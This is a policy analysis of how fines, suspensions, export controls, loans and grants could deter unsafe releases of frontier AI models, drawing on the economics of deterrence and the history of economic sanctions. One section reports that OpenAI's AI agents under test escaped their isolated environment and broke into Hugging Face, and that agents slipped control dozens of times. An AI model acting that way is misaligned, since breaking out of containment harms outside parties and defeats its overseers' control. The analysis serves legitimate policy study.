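# Sanctions and conditional financing as ways to deter unsafe AI releases

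## Which financial levers can be used on an AI developer, and who holds them?

States have long cut off trade with other states, and banks have long called in loans, usually in the hope of changing the other party's behaviour. Researchers on AI policy have asked whether similar pressure could make the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, withhold an unsafe model or put safeguards in place before releasing it. These companies need a great deal of capital and computing hardware, as well as customers in many countries, so anyone who can restrict their access to these can put pressure on them. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of misuse or malfunction, such as a filter or a test before release. Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, either as an online service or as files to download.

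A sanction is a loss of trade, finance, market access or money that someone imposes or threatens because of what the target did or may do. For example, a supermarket sanctions a dairy if it stops buying from the dairy for watering down its milk. Conditional financing is funding that the funder provides, continues or renews only if the recipient meets stated conditions, as when a bank pays for a new house in stages and has a surveyor check the work before each payment.

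Deterrence means preventing an act by making the target expect to lose more than it would gain. A speed camera deters drivers who know where it is. Compellence means pressing a target that has already acted to stop or undo what it did, as when a town fines a homeowner daily until he pulls down an illegal garage. Denial means withholding what the target needs, so that it cannot act even if it wants to. A friend who takes a drunk driver's keys is using denial. Relief means lifting a sanction or paying withheld money once the target complies, as when a customer holds back the last tenth of a builder's fee until the roof stops leaking. Compellence depends on relief, because a target gains nothing by giving in if it expects the sanction to continue anyway.

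### The levers and their holders

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the US federal government's existing powers over advanced AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They judged that export controls were already in use and likely to be used more, that emergency economic sanctions were in use and could be used more, and that conditions on federal funding were reasonably likely. They thought foreign investment review was unlikely to serve as a direct control, although the reviewing committee can recommend that an investment be cancelled or unwound. The paper concluded that existing powers do not amount to a licensing system for advanced models, and that some would face serious challenges in court if officials used them to license models.

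Other governments and private firms hold further levers. The speeds below are rough and follow from the procedure that each lever requires.

| Lever | Who holds it | What triggers it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | European Commission; attorneys general of US states | Breach of a legal duty, such as the duty to report an incident | Months to years, with a hearing or a lawsuit first |
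| Ban from a market | Governments and regulators, including the European Commission | A type of system that the law forbids, or a model that breaks the rules | At once when the order takes effect, though an inquiry may come first |
| Export licence | US Commerce Department and its counterparts abroad | A request to send controlled goods, software or data to another country | Before the shipment leaves |
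| Trade blacklist | US Commerce Department (the Entity List); the President, under emergency powers | An official finding that an organisation threatens security or foreign policy | On the day of listing |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Government agencies that buy AI | Failure to meet the terms, or a judgement that the supplier is a risk | At the next award or renewal, sooner if the agency may terminate |
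| Grant | Public funders and foundations | A missed condition | At the next instalment |
| Loan | Banks, bondholders and other lenders | Breach of a promise in the contract | At the next drawdown, or after any period for repair |
| Equity | Investors; governments that review foreign investment | Failure to meet the terms of an investment | Mostly at the next funding round |
| Payment services | Card networks, banks and payment processors | Breach of the network's or the processor's rules | Days to weeks |
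| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | A risk that the insurer will not cover, or breach of the policy | Usually at the yearly renewal |

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that may receive American goods and technology only under licence. A listing applies to the recipient, unlike an ordinary export licence, which applies to a shipment. Both most obviously affect foreign developers that want American chips, but they can also affect an American developer because, as Bullock and colleagues note, the export rules cover software and data.

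The same lever can have different effects in different markets. Refusing to sell chips to a developer denies it those chips if nobody else makes comparable ones. If there is a second seller, the refusal only raises the developer's costs, and it succeeds only if those costs change the developer's plans.

Using a lever may also hurt its holder. California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, but its attorney general still sued OpenAI in November.

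### The penalties now in law

The heaviest statutory fines are European. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

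The European Commission's *Article 101* (official text as of July 2026) allows the Commission to fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider must have either broken the AI Act's substantive rules or failed to cooperate, by giving misleading answers, refusing to let the Commission evaluate the model, or disregarding a corrective measure that the Commission requested. Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice may afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

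Besides its financial powers, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A separate part of the act bans certain systems outright. From 2 December 2026 the ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

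American penalties are far smaller. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* shows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these from $10 million and $30 million. Illinois, whose governor signed its act in July 2026, set the same maximums of $1 million and $3 million.

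These penalties apply to "large frontier developers", which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at that threshold and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion. California would have to prove about 600 violations by the larger company to match the European ceiling, assuming one euro equals one dollar.

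What triggers a penalty matters as much as its size. In California, a developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, makes a statement the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own published safety framework. New York penalizes the same violations. Illinois also penalizes failure to obtain an independent audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audits must be annual, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. None of the three states lists releasing a dangerous model as a violation. A developer therefore faces little risk of a penalty if it publishes an undemanding framework that covers everything the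 statute requires and then follows it.

No authority appears to have imposed any of the frontier-developer penalties by early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have done so, because their acts take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 with its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so.

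The European Commission's AI Office has begun enforcement with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the Office's powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, and a fine could follow.

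It is hard to predict how long a fine would take. Under a draft procedure, the Commission would have five years to impose one, and each of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026). The Commission may move much faster, but a developer could still be fined for a model it replaced years earlier. The prospect of such a fine may deter a developer that believes in it, but it will not remove a dangerous model from the market quickly.

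### Hosted models and open weights

Whether pressure after launch is useful depends on how the model was released. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can add a filter overnight, cut off a customer or switch the model off. An order such as the one against Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 can therefore still work after launch, and if it is lifted, the developer can switch the service back on. Withdrawing the model does not undo any harm users have already done, but it prevents more.

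Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer does not control the downloaded copies, and whoever has one can alter it to remove the model's safeguards. The copies would still run even if a regulator fined the developer into bankruptcy. The regulator could slow the spread by making the developer take down the download page and pressing other websites to remove their copies. It could also forbid companies in its territory to build products on the model. Most law-abiding companies would obey, but the people whose misuse causes the most worry probably would not.

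Pressure on the developer of an open-weight model can therefore affect that model only if it comes before release, as a credible threat, withheld chips or money, or financing that depends on tests. A fine after release can influence only the next release, by that developer or by a rival who has seen what happened. This makes the levers in the table that work through prior permission or staged payment especially useful. The fines in the AI Act and the state laws come too late, except to the extent that developers anticipate them.

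Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would launch products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Models that are still in testing

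In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in a supposedly isolated environment. One of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The models powered AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California alleges that the attack involved some 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Because the harm came from a test, a penalty for an unsafe launch would not have applied.

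A financial lever tied to release may lead a developer to concentrate safeguards on its public models and neglect its internal work. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. If that is right, pressure at release protects customers but leaves outsiders exposed to the experiments. No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

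Existing law only partly covers models that are still in testing. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An unreleased model can therefore create a duty to report, though the penalty for failing to do so is capped at $1 million. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the intrusion it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

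European law is less settled. Some lawyers hold that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a broader view, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Developers may well contest that reading in court. Even if it prevails, the Commission could act only once a model had escaped, so the rules would make testing safer only if developers feared the consequences.

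California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, rests on two general grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires a release. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently and reach a far higher total. The other remedies are a larger threat to OpenAI. The state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and surrender its profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

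The lawsuit is a form of compellence, and its effect will be hard to isolate. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had already announced more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents in response to the intrusion, so the lawsuit did not prompt those promises. It could still make them enforceable in court.

Private contracts can apply before a model is released or escapes. A lender can write a loan covenant about how a developer runs its tests as easily as about what it sells. A covenant is a promise, and if the developer breaks it, the lender can demand repayment.

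## When would a threatened loss change the decision to release?

A fine, a suspended licence and a recalled loan are all possible losses, which a developer weighs against what it would have to give up to avoid them. *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in some other way. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

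Suppose an offence brings an income of Y and, with probability p, a punishment equivalent to losing f. Becker wrote the offender's expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U measures how much the person values each level of income. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this simplifies to Y − pf. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters such a person as well as a certain fine of $100.

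### The compliance condition

Suppose a developer has finished a model and could release it today. Adding safeguards first would cost it D, mostly through delay. If it releases the model without them, it suffers a loss L with probability p. If it adds them, it still suffers that loss with probability e, because officials may make mistakes or have other reasons to punish it.

The expected cost of adding safeguards is D + eL, and the expected cost of releasing without them is pL. The developer complies only if D + eL is less than pL, which rearranges to:

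(p − e)L > D

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive the same condition in different symbols. They point out that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence, as acquitting the guilty does, because both reduce the difference in expected punishment between breaking the law and obeying it. If e equals p, even an enormous L has no effect. A developer is in this position if it expects a hostile government to punish it whatever it does.

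D includes the revenue the developer loses while it waits, the cost of the safeguards, and the loss of any customers who go elsewhere. Faster testing reduces D. L includes fines, suspended sales, cancelled contracts and higher financing costs.

The probability p is smaller than it may look, because four steps must succeed in turn. Someone has to notice the missing safeguard, someone has to prove it was missing, an authority has to act, and the penalty has to survive in court. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, p is only 41%. The AI Act makes proof easier for systems it classes as high-risk, because their providers must build in automatic logging and keep the logs for at least six months. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) treats these logs as evidence that claimants previously lacked.

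The developer also has some control over p. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a company that sells AI and chooses how easy its system is to audit, which affects whether a harmful failure leaves usable evidence. The company can therefore reduce its expected penalty without making anything safer, unless buyers or regulators insist on a minimum level of auditability.

If e is zero, a risk-neutral company cares only about the product of p and L. A government could then save money by catching few offenders and punishing them very heavily, as Becker noted English-speaking countries tended to do in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But if offenders enjoy risk, raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and the reverse is true if they dislike risk. Becker cites early studies of seven American felonies, which usually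 found that the chance of conviction had the larger effect. Whether the boards of AI companies respond the same way is unknown.

### A worked example

Anthropic is a convenient example because it disclosed its finances in the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share offering. The delay, the model's value and the probabilities below are illustrative assumptions.

In May 2026 Anthropic put its run rate, which is its current revenue scaled up to a full year, at $47 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports a consistent figure from the prospectus, second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion. If a new model would bring in 10% of the run rate, or $4.7 billion a year, and adding safeguards would delay it by six weeks, D is $4.7 billion × 42/365, or about $541 million. If p is 0.5 and e is 0.05, L must exceed $541 million divided by 0.45, which is about $1.2 billion.

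The European ceiling of 3% of annual turnover is far below this. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4,585 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), so the largest fine based on that year would be $138 million. Suspending the new model for 18 days, the length of time the 2026 order kept Fable 5 off the market, would cost about $232 million.

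| Threatened loss | L | (p − e)L | Enough to outweigh a $541 million delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of 2025 turnover | $138 million | $62 million | No |
| 18-day suspension of the new model | $232 million | $104 million | No |
| Both together | $369 million | $166 million | No |
| 94-day suspension of the new model | $1,210 million | $545 million | Yes, just |
| 18-day suspension of all Anthropic's products | $2,318 million | $1,043 million | Yes |

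More inspectors would not make the fine an effective deterrent, because even if punishment were certain and officials never made a mistake, Anthropic would lose $138 million by releasing at once and $541 million by waiting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the opposite result for India's data protection law, where compliance costs a company an illustrative 100 million rupees a year and a breach could cost it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. A 3% chance of punishment is then enough to deter the company, so deterrence depends on whether the regulator can detect breaches. Whether a regulator should raise the chance of punishment (p) or the size of the loss (L) depends on how expensive compliance is, and holding back a successful AI model is very expensive.

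Suspensions have an advantage over fines because the loss they impose rises with what the developer stands to gain. If the delay and the suspension affect the same model, its daily revenue cancels out of the condition. For the developer to accept a six-week delay, the threatened suspension must then be longer than 42/0.45, or about 93 days, however much the model earns. An order covering all of Anthropic's products would need to last only a little over nine days, since it would also put the other 90% of the company's revenue at stake.

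Revenue is a crude measure of these losses, because customers who cannot get the new model may pay for an older one, and a company that serves fewer requests needs less computing power. If these two effects offset half of Anthropic's lost revenue, D would fall to about $271 million and the necessary L to about $600 million, which is still more than four times the fine.

### Why turnover-based fines lag

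A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for a company with steady sales. Anthropic was earning about $129 million a day at its May run rate, so a fine based on its 2025 turnover would have equalled little more than one day of revenue. The difference is due to its rapid growth. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

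If "the preceding financial year" means the year before the fine rather than the year before the release, a slow regulator can impose a larger fine on a growing company, though only long after the release. Suppose that Anthropic released the model in mid-2026 and the Commission fined it in 2027. The Commission would then base the maximum fine on 2026 turnover. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of that year, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). If it earned as much in each remaining quarter as in the second quarter, its turnover for the year would be $39.4 billion and the maximum fine would be $1.18 billion, just short of the $1.2 billion needed.

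### What rivals change

This example considers a developer on its own. A developer with a competitor close behind may lose its lead by waiting, and that lead can be worth far more than six weeks of sales. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues studied such races using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn the most.

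In one model, two developers compete over many rounds. Each can pay for safety precautions and advance one step per round, or skip them and advance faster. Both earn a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish receives a large prize, split if they tie. If the winner has skipped precautions, it may lose everything it has gained in a disaster. In the main simulations, the developers share 4 units of income per round for about 100 rounds, and the prize is 10,000 units.

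Suppose an unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast as a safe one. Han and colleagues find that safe development then prevails without intervention if the risk of disaster is above 78%. If the risk is below 33%, developers do better on average when they all skip precautions, and they come to do so. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but unsafe developers always reach the prize before safe ones, so unsafe development spreads.

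Han and colleagues then added developers who are always safe and respond to what the other developer did in the previous round. A punisher slows down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe one, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows down the developer that makes it.

Punishment reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk, even when it slowed the punisher as much as its target. Punishment severe enough to stop both completely favoured safety throughout that range. Rewards usually did less, except when they set the giver back a lot but helped the recipient much more. Rewarders remained rare, since a safe developer does better by accepting rewards and giving none, but they helped other safe developers become more common.

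Han and colleagues advise against punishment when the risk is low, because highly effective punishment suppressed fast development that benefited developers as a group. They therefore consider rewards safer when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is. They would reserve strong punishment for technologies that people can recognise early as dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

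This advice seems too lenient for AI releases, because a disaster in Han and colleagues' model ruins only the developer that took the risk. AI can also harm outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Counting that harm would narrow the range in which cutting corners benefits everyone, and might eliminate it. The model also has competitors rather than governments impose the punishment, and competitors may have other reasons to slow each other down.

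When Han and colleagues added a chance that unsafe developers would be caught in each round and lose that round's payoff, their results barely changed. If the final prize is much larger than current income, losing current income hardly matters to a developer, but losing speed does. Financial pressure on a company in such a race would therefore work better if it slowed the company down, as a suspension or a refusal to supply chips might, than if it took only cash.

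If a funder pays R only to developers that add safeguards, the compliance condition becomes (p − e)L + R > D. In the Anthropic example, a payment of $300 million would reduce the necessary L from $1.2 billion to about $536 million. This part of the incentive works even if the developer doesn't fear getting caught, though the funder still has to check that the safeguards exist.

### Evidence from people playing the race

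*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round, for at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe choices paid more and moved the player forward one and a half times as fast. They also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For a player who chose unsafe development in every round, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

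Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In a simplified version of the game that they analysed mathematically, the equilibrium is unsafe play at 60% and mostly safe play at 90%, so participants who calculated as Becker assumed should have played more safely at the higher level. The opponent's behaviour predicted players' choices better than the maximum risk did. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

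These findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating them as causal. Participants in a short online game also don't represent a board with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake very well. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that increasing L will change much while a rival is visibly cutting corners. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it. The models' policies were more extreme than those of human players, so the models are not a good substitute for human subjects.

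### Shared disasters and private penalties

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, need a penalty even if a release could be catastrophic for them too. He assumes that the loser of the race gets almost nothing and that a disaster strikes both players, whoever causes it. A player who holds back does not escape the disaster if the rival goes ahead, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice between deploying and waiting. In the terms used above, the disaster resembles a penalty for which e equals p.

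Tan calls the resulting range of conditions the "suicide region", because players there rationally deploy even though they expect a loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. A penalty that falls only on the player who deploys does not cancel out, and in Tan's two-player game it eliminates the region if it equals the harm to both players combined. Sharing the winner's prize also works, because it makes coming second less bad.

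Enforcement is the weak point, since no court can collect damages after a disaster that destroys the courts. Tan recognises this but argues that the threat can still deter, because a developer cannot tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable, and the same safeguards protect against survivable and unsurvivable failures. That is plausible for a company that takes survivable failures seriously, but the threat would not deter one that expects either complete success or the end of the world.

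Tan's conclusion also depends on when the players choose. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So a threat may do more good before companies commit to a race than afterwards.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving the technology has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves and a cautious public competitor can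 each help in some circumstances.

A voluntary scheme might avoid the need for penalties. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on Tan's model, proposes that participants pay into a fund from the race's surplus to speed up safety research. But the companies that most need to slow down have the least reason to join.

### When the assumptions fail

A delay would cost much more if the race has a single winner. In October 2026 some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to CNA. If a six-week delay reduced that value by 1%, D would be $15 billion instead of $541 million, and L would have to exceed $33 billion. Anthropic does seem concerned about its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond admitting outside evaluators, and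 that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot use AI to improve AI. However, a prospectus has to warn investors about competition, so this is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a six-week delay.

Most race models assume a single winner, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), but several AI systems may well coexist, and market structures can favour cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both attracted large numbers of paying customers. If that continues, a developer that briefly delays a release loses some sales but stays in business, so ordinary penalties can deter unsafe releases.

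Limited liability sets a ceiling on L, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic could easily pay $1.2 billion, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express. A start-up with $200 million could not be deterred at the same p and e if waiting would cost it $100 million, because L would have to exceed $222 million. Even a rich company may be unable to pay a fine large enough to reflect a very large harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine must equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment to make a company weigh the full harm it causes. For a $100 billion disaster and a probability of 0.5, the fine would be $200 billion, more than Anthropic's cash and short-term investments combined.

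Executives may also care less about the future than the condition implies. The benefit of an early release is immediate, while a fine may come years later, after the people who made the decision have left. If a company discounts the future at 20% a year, a $1.2 billion penalty due in five years is worth about $480 million today. The penalty would have to be about $3 billion to match an immediate loss of $1.2 billion. Suspensions and withheld loan instalments avoid most of this problem because they take effect quickly.

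The effect of a threatened loss is harder to predict when nobody is sure which releases count as unsafe. Vague rules make mistakes more likely in both directions, which lowers p and raises e. This weakens deterrence if the developer can only choose whether to comply. In the Anthropic example, raising e from 0.05 to 0.25 increases the necessary L to nearly $2.2 billion. But a developer can usually add a little more testing or a slightly stricter filter. Polinsky and Shavell show that people in this position often take excessive precautions, because each extra one makes a wrongful penalty less likely. A vague standard could therefore make a wealthy, cautious developer delay harmless models while a less careful one ignores the standard.

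Another drawback of a precise standard is that a company that meets it has no reason to limit how much it does. Polinsky and Shavell make this point by comparing rules that punish a missing precaution with rules that make a company pay for any harm it causes. A developer could meet every testing requirement and then release far more models than it would if it had to pay for the harm they caused.

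The effect of a safety standard also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general technology and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a safety requirement can make the finished product less safe, because each company adjusts its effort to what it expects of the other. However, a well-targeted requirement can improve both safety and profits.

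Some advocates would raise p by paying people to report violations. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes "fine-insured bounties", under which whoever reported a forbidden AI project would receive the fine. Developers would insure themselves against the fines, and insurers would charge careless developers higher premiums. An employee who knew about a skipped test would have a strong reason to report it. But large rewards would also attract false or trivial accusations, and e would rise along with p if judges could not reliably tell these from real violations. *Making It Global* also acknowledges that unsafe projects could move to countries without such a law, so it calls for a treaty, a coalition or American enforcement abroad.

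## How often have economic sanctions changed what their targets do?

The compliance condition is hard to test on AI developers because governments have only recently begun to threaten them. Governments have threatened each other with economic losses for much longer, and they do it increasingly often. The Global Sanctions Data Base lists about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier.

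### How researchers count success

Published success rates run from about 4% to 56%, largely because researchers count different things. The best-known count, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup. It splits some cases by target, goal or phase, and so scores 204 episodes.

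They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. Since 2 × 4 is 8, an episode needs at least a 3 on both. Seventy episodes, or 34%, met this standard. The standard is fairly low, because a 9 means only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the government partly achieved. Hufbauer himself calls the team's standards "tolerant" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

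In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) rechecked the 40 successes that the team had claimed among 115 cases in its 1990 edition, and accepted five. He concluded that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions under his definition, which covers attempts to change a government's political behaviour but not trade disputes or efforts to weaken an enemy's army. He judged the last three indeterminate. His count lowers the success rate from about a third to 4%.

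Most of this disagreement is about force. Counting the 18 cases settled by force as successes would bring the rate to 20%. Pape asks whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether they helped, and argue that they were often a necessary part of a mainly military campaign, so both can be right. But the 2007 edition tends to support Pape where the target was already hostile to the sanctioning government. Only nine such episodes count as successes, and seven of those involved force or the threat of it. Four of the seven come from the Second World War, which the team scored separately for two enemies and two goals. Sanctions may well have helped to win that war, but that is little evidence of what they can do in peacetime.

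Pape also criticises definitions of success that are too generous. He quotes the political scientist David Baldwin, who held that harming a target for its defiance is already a partial success. Pape replies that sanctions could then never fail. The same problem would arise if a regulator counted every fine it collected as a success, even when the developer paid and kept releasing models as before.

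Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched more broadly, looking through news archives for threats of sanctions as well as sanctions themselves. They found 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government made a threat but never carried it out. Almost half of the cases were purely about trade. The target gave in partly or fully in 384 cases, which is 27% of the total, or 37.5% of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the number to 576, which is 41% of the total, or 56% of the known outcomes. In a settlement the sanctioning government usually gives something up too, so the higher figures include many compromises.

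In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk report separate success rates for different purposes. Their figures come from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a research group that studied United Nations sanctions on particular people, companies or sectors. Sanctions meant to coerce the target into changing its behaviour worked 10% of the time. Those meant to constrain the target by making its activities harder or more expensive, or to signal disapproval to it and to others, worked 27% of the time. The data cover only 63 episodes, so the 10% rate represents at most about six successes.

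Constraining a target is a partial form of denial. The success of sanctions meant as signals is harder to judge. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge that some sanctions they score as failures, such as the American sanctions on China after the Tiananmen Square massacre, may have achieved their real purpose.

| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes, 1914–2000 | The goal is at least partly met and sanctions made at least a modest contribution | 34% |
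| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target concedes a political demand without the use of force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gives in partly or fully | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% |
| Biersteker and van Bergeijk | UN targeted sanctions | The target changes its behaviour | 10% |
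| Biersteker and van Bergeijk | The same | The sanctions constrain the target or send the intended signal | 27% |

Summaries for general readers usually give a middling success rate. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) puts it at about 30%, and CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) gives about 40% as the academic consensus. A single average is not much use for planning a threat, though. The low estimates are a better guide for a government that wants a hostile state to abandon an important policy and will not use force.

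### The targets that give in early

A selection effect may bias all of these rates. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so a target that is going to give in does better to do so before sanctions start. The targets that are sanctioned are therefore mostly the stubborn ones.

Suppose a government threatens to sanction 100 others. Sixty would lose more from sanctions than from complying, and 40 would lose less. Of the 60, 45 believe the threat and comply at once, while 15 think it is a bluff. The government then sanctions those 15 and the 40 holdouts. The 15 realize the threat was real and give in, but the 40 do not. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds 15 successes in 55 cases, or 27%, although the pressure worked on 60 of the 100 targets.

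Now suppose the government has a reputation for carrying out its threats, so that only five targets suspect a bluff. It imposes sanctions on 45 governments, and five of them (11%) give in. The pressure still works on 60 targets and costs everyone less, but the success rate of imposed sanctions is lower than before. A low success rate for imposed sanctions is therefore just as compatible with very effective threats as with threats that hardly ever work, so researchers need data on the threats themselves.

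In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for data on threatened sanctions. Only five of the 116 cases in Hufbauer and colleagues' 1990 data had ended at the threat stage. Successful threats are easy to miss because a government that yields would rather keep it quiet, and the government that made the threat may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner therefore studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, in which officials follow a formal procedure and make their threats openly. He counted a case as a success only if the target carried out its promises.

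| Type of dispute | Successes where the US only threatened | Successes where the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
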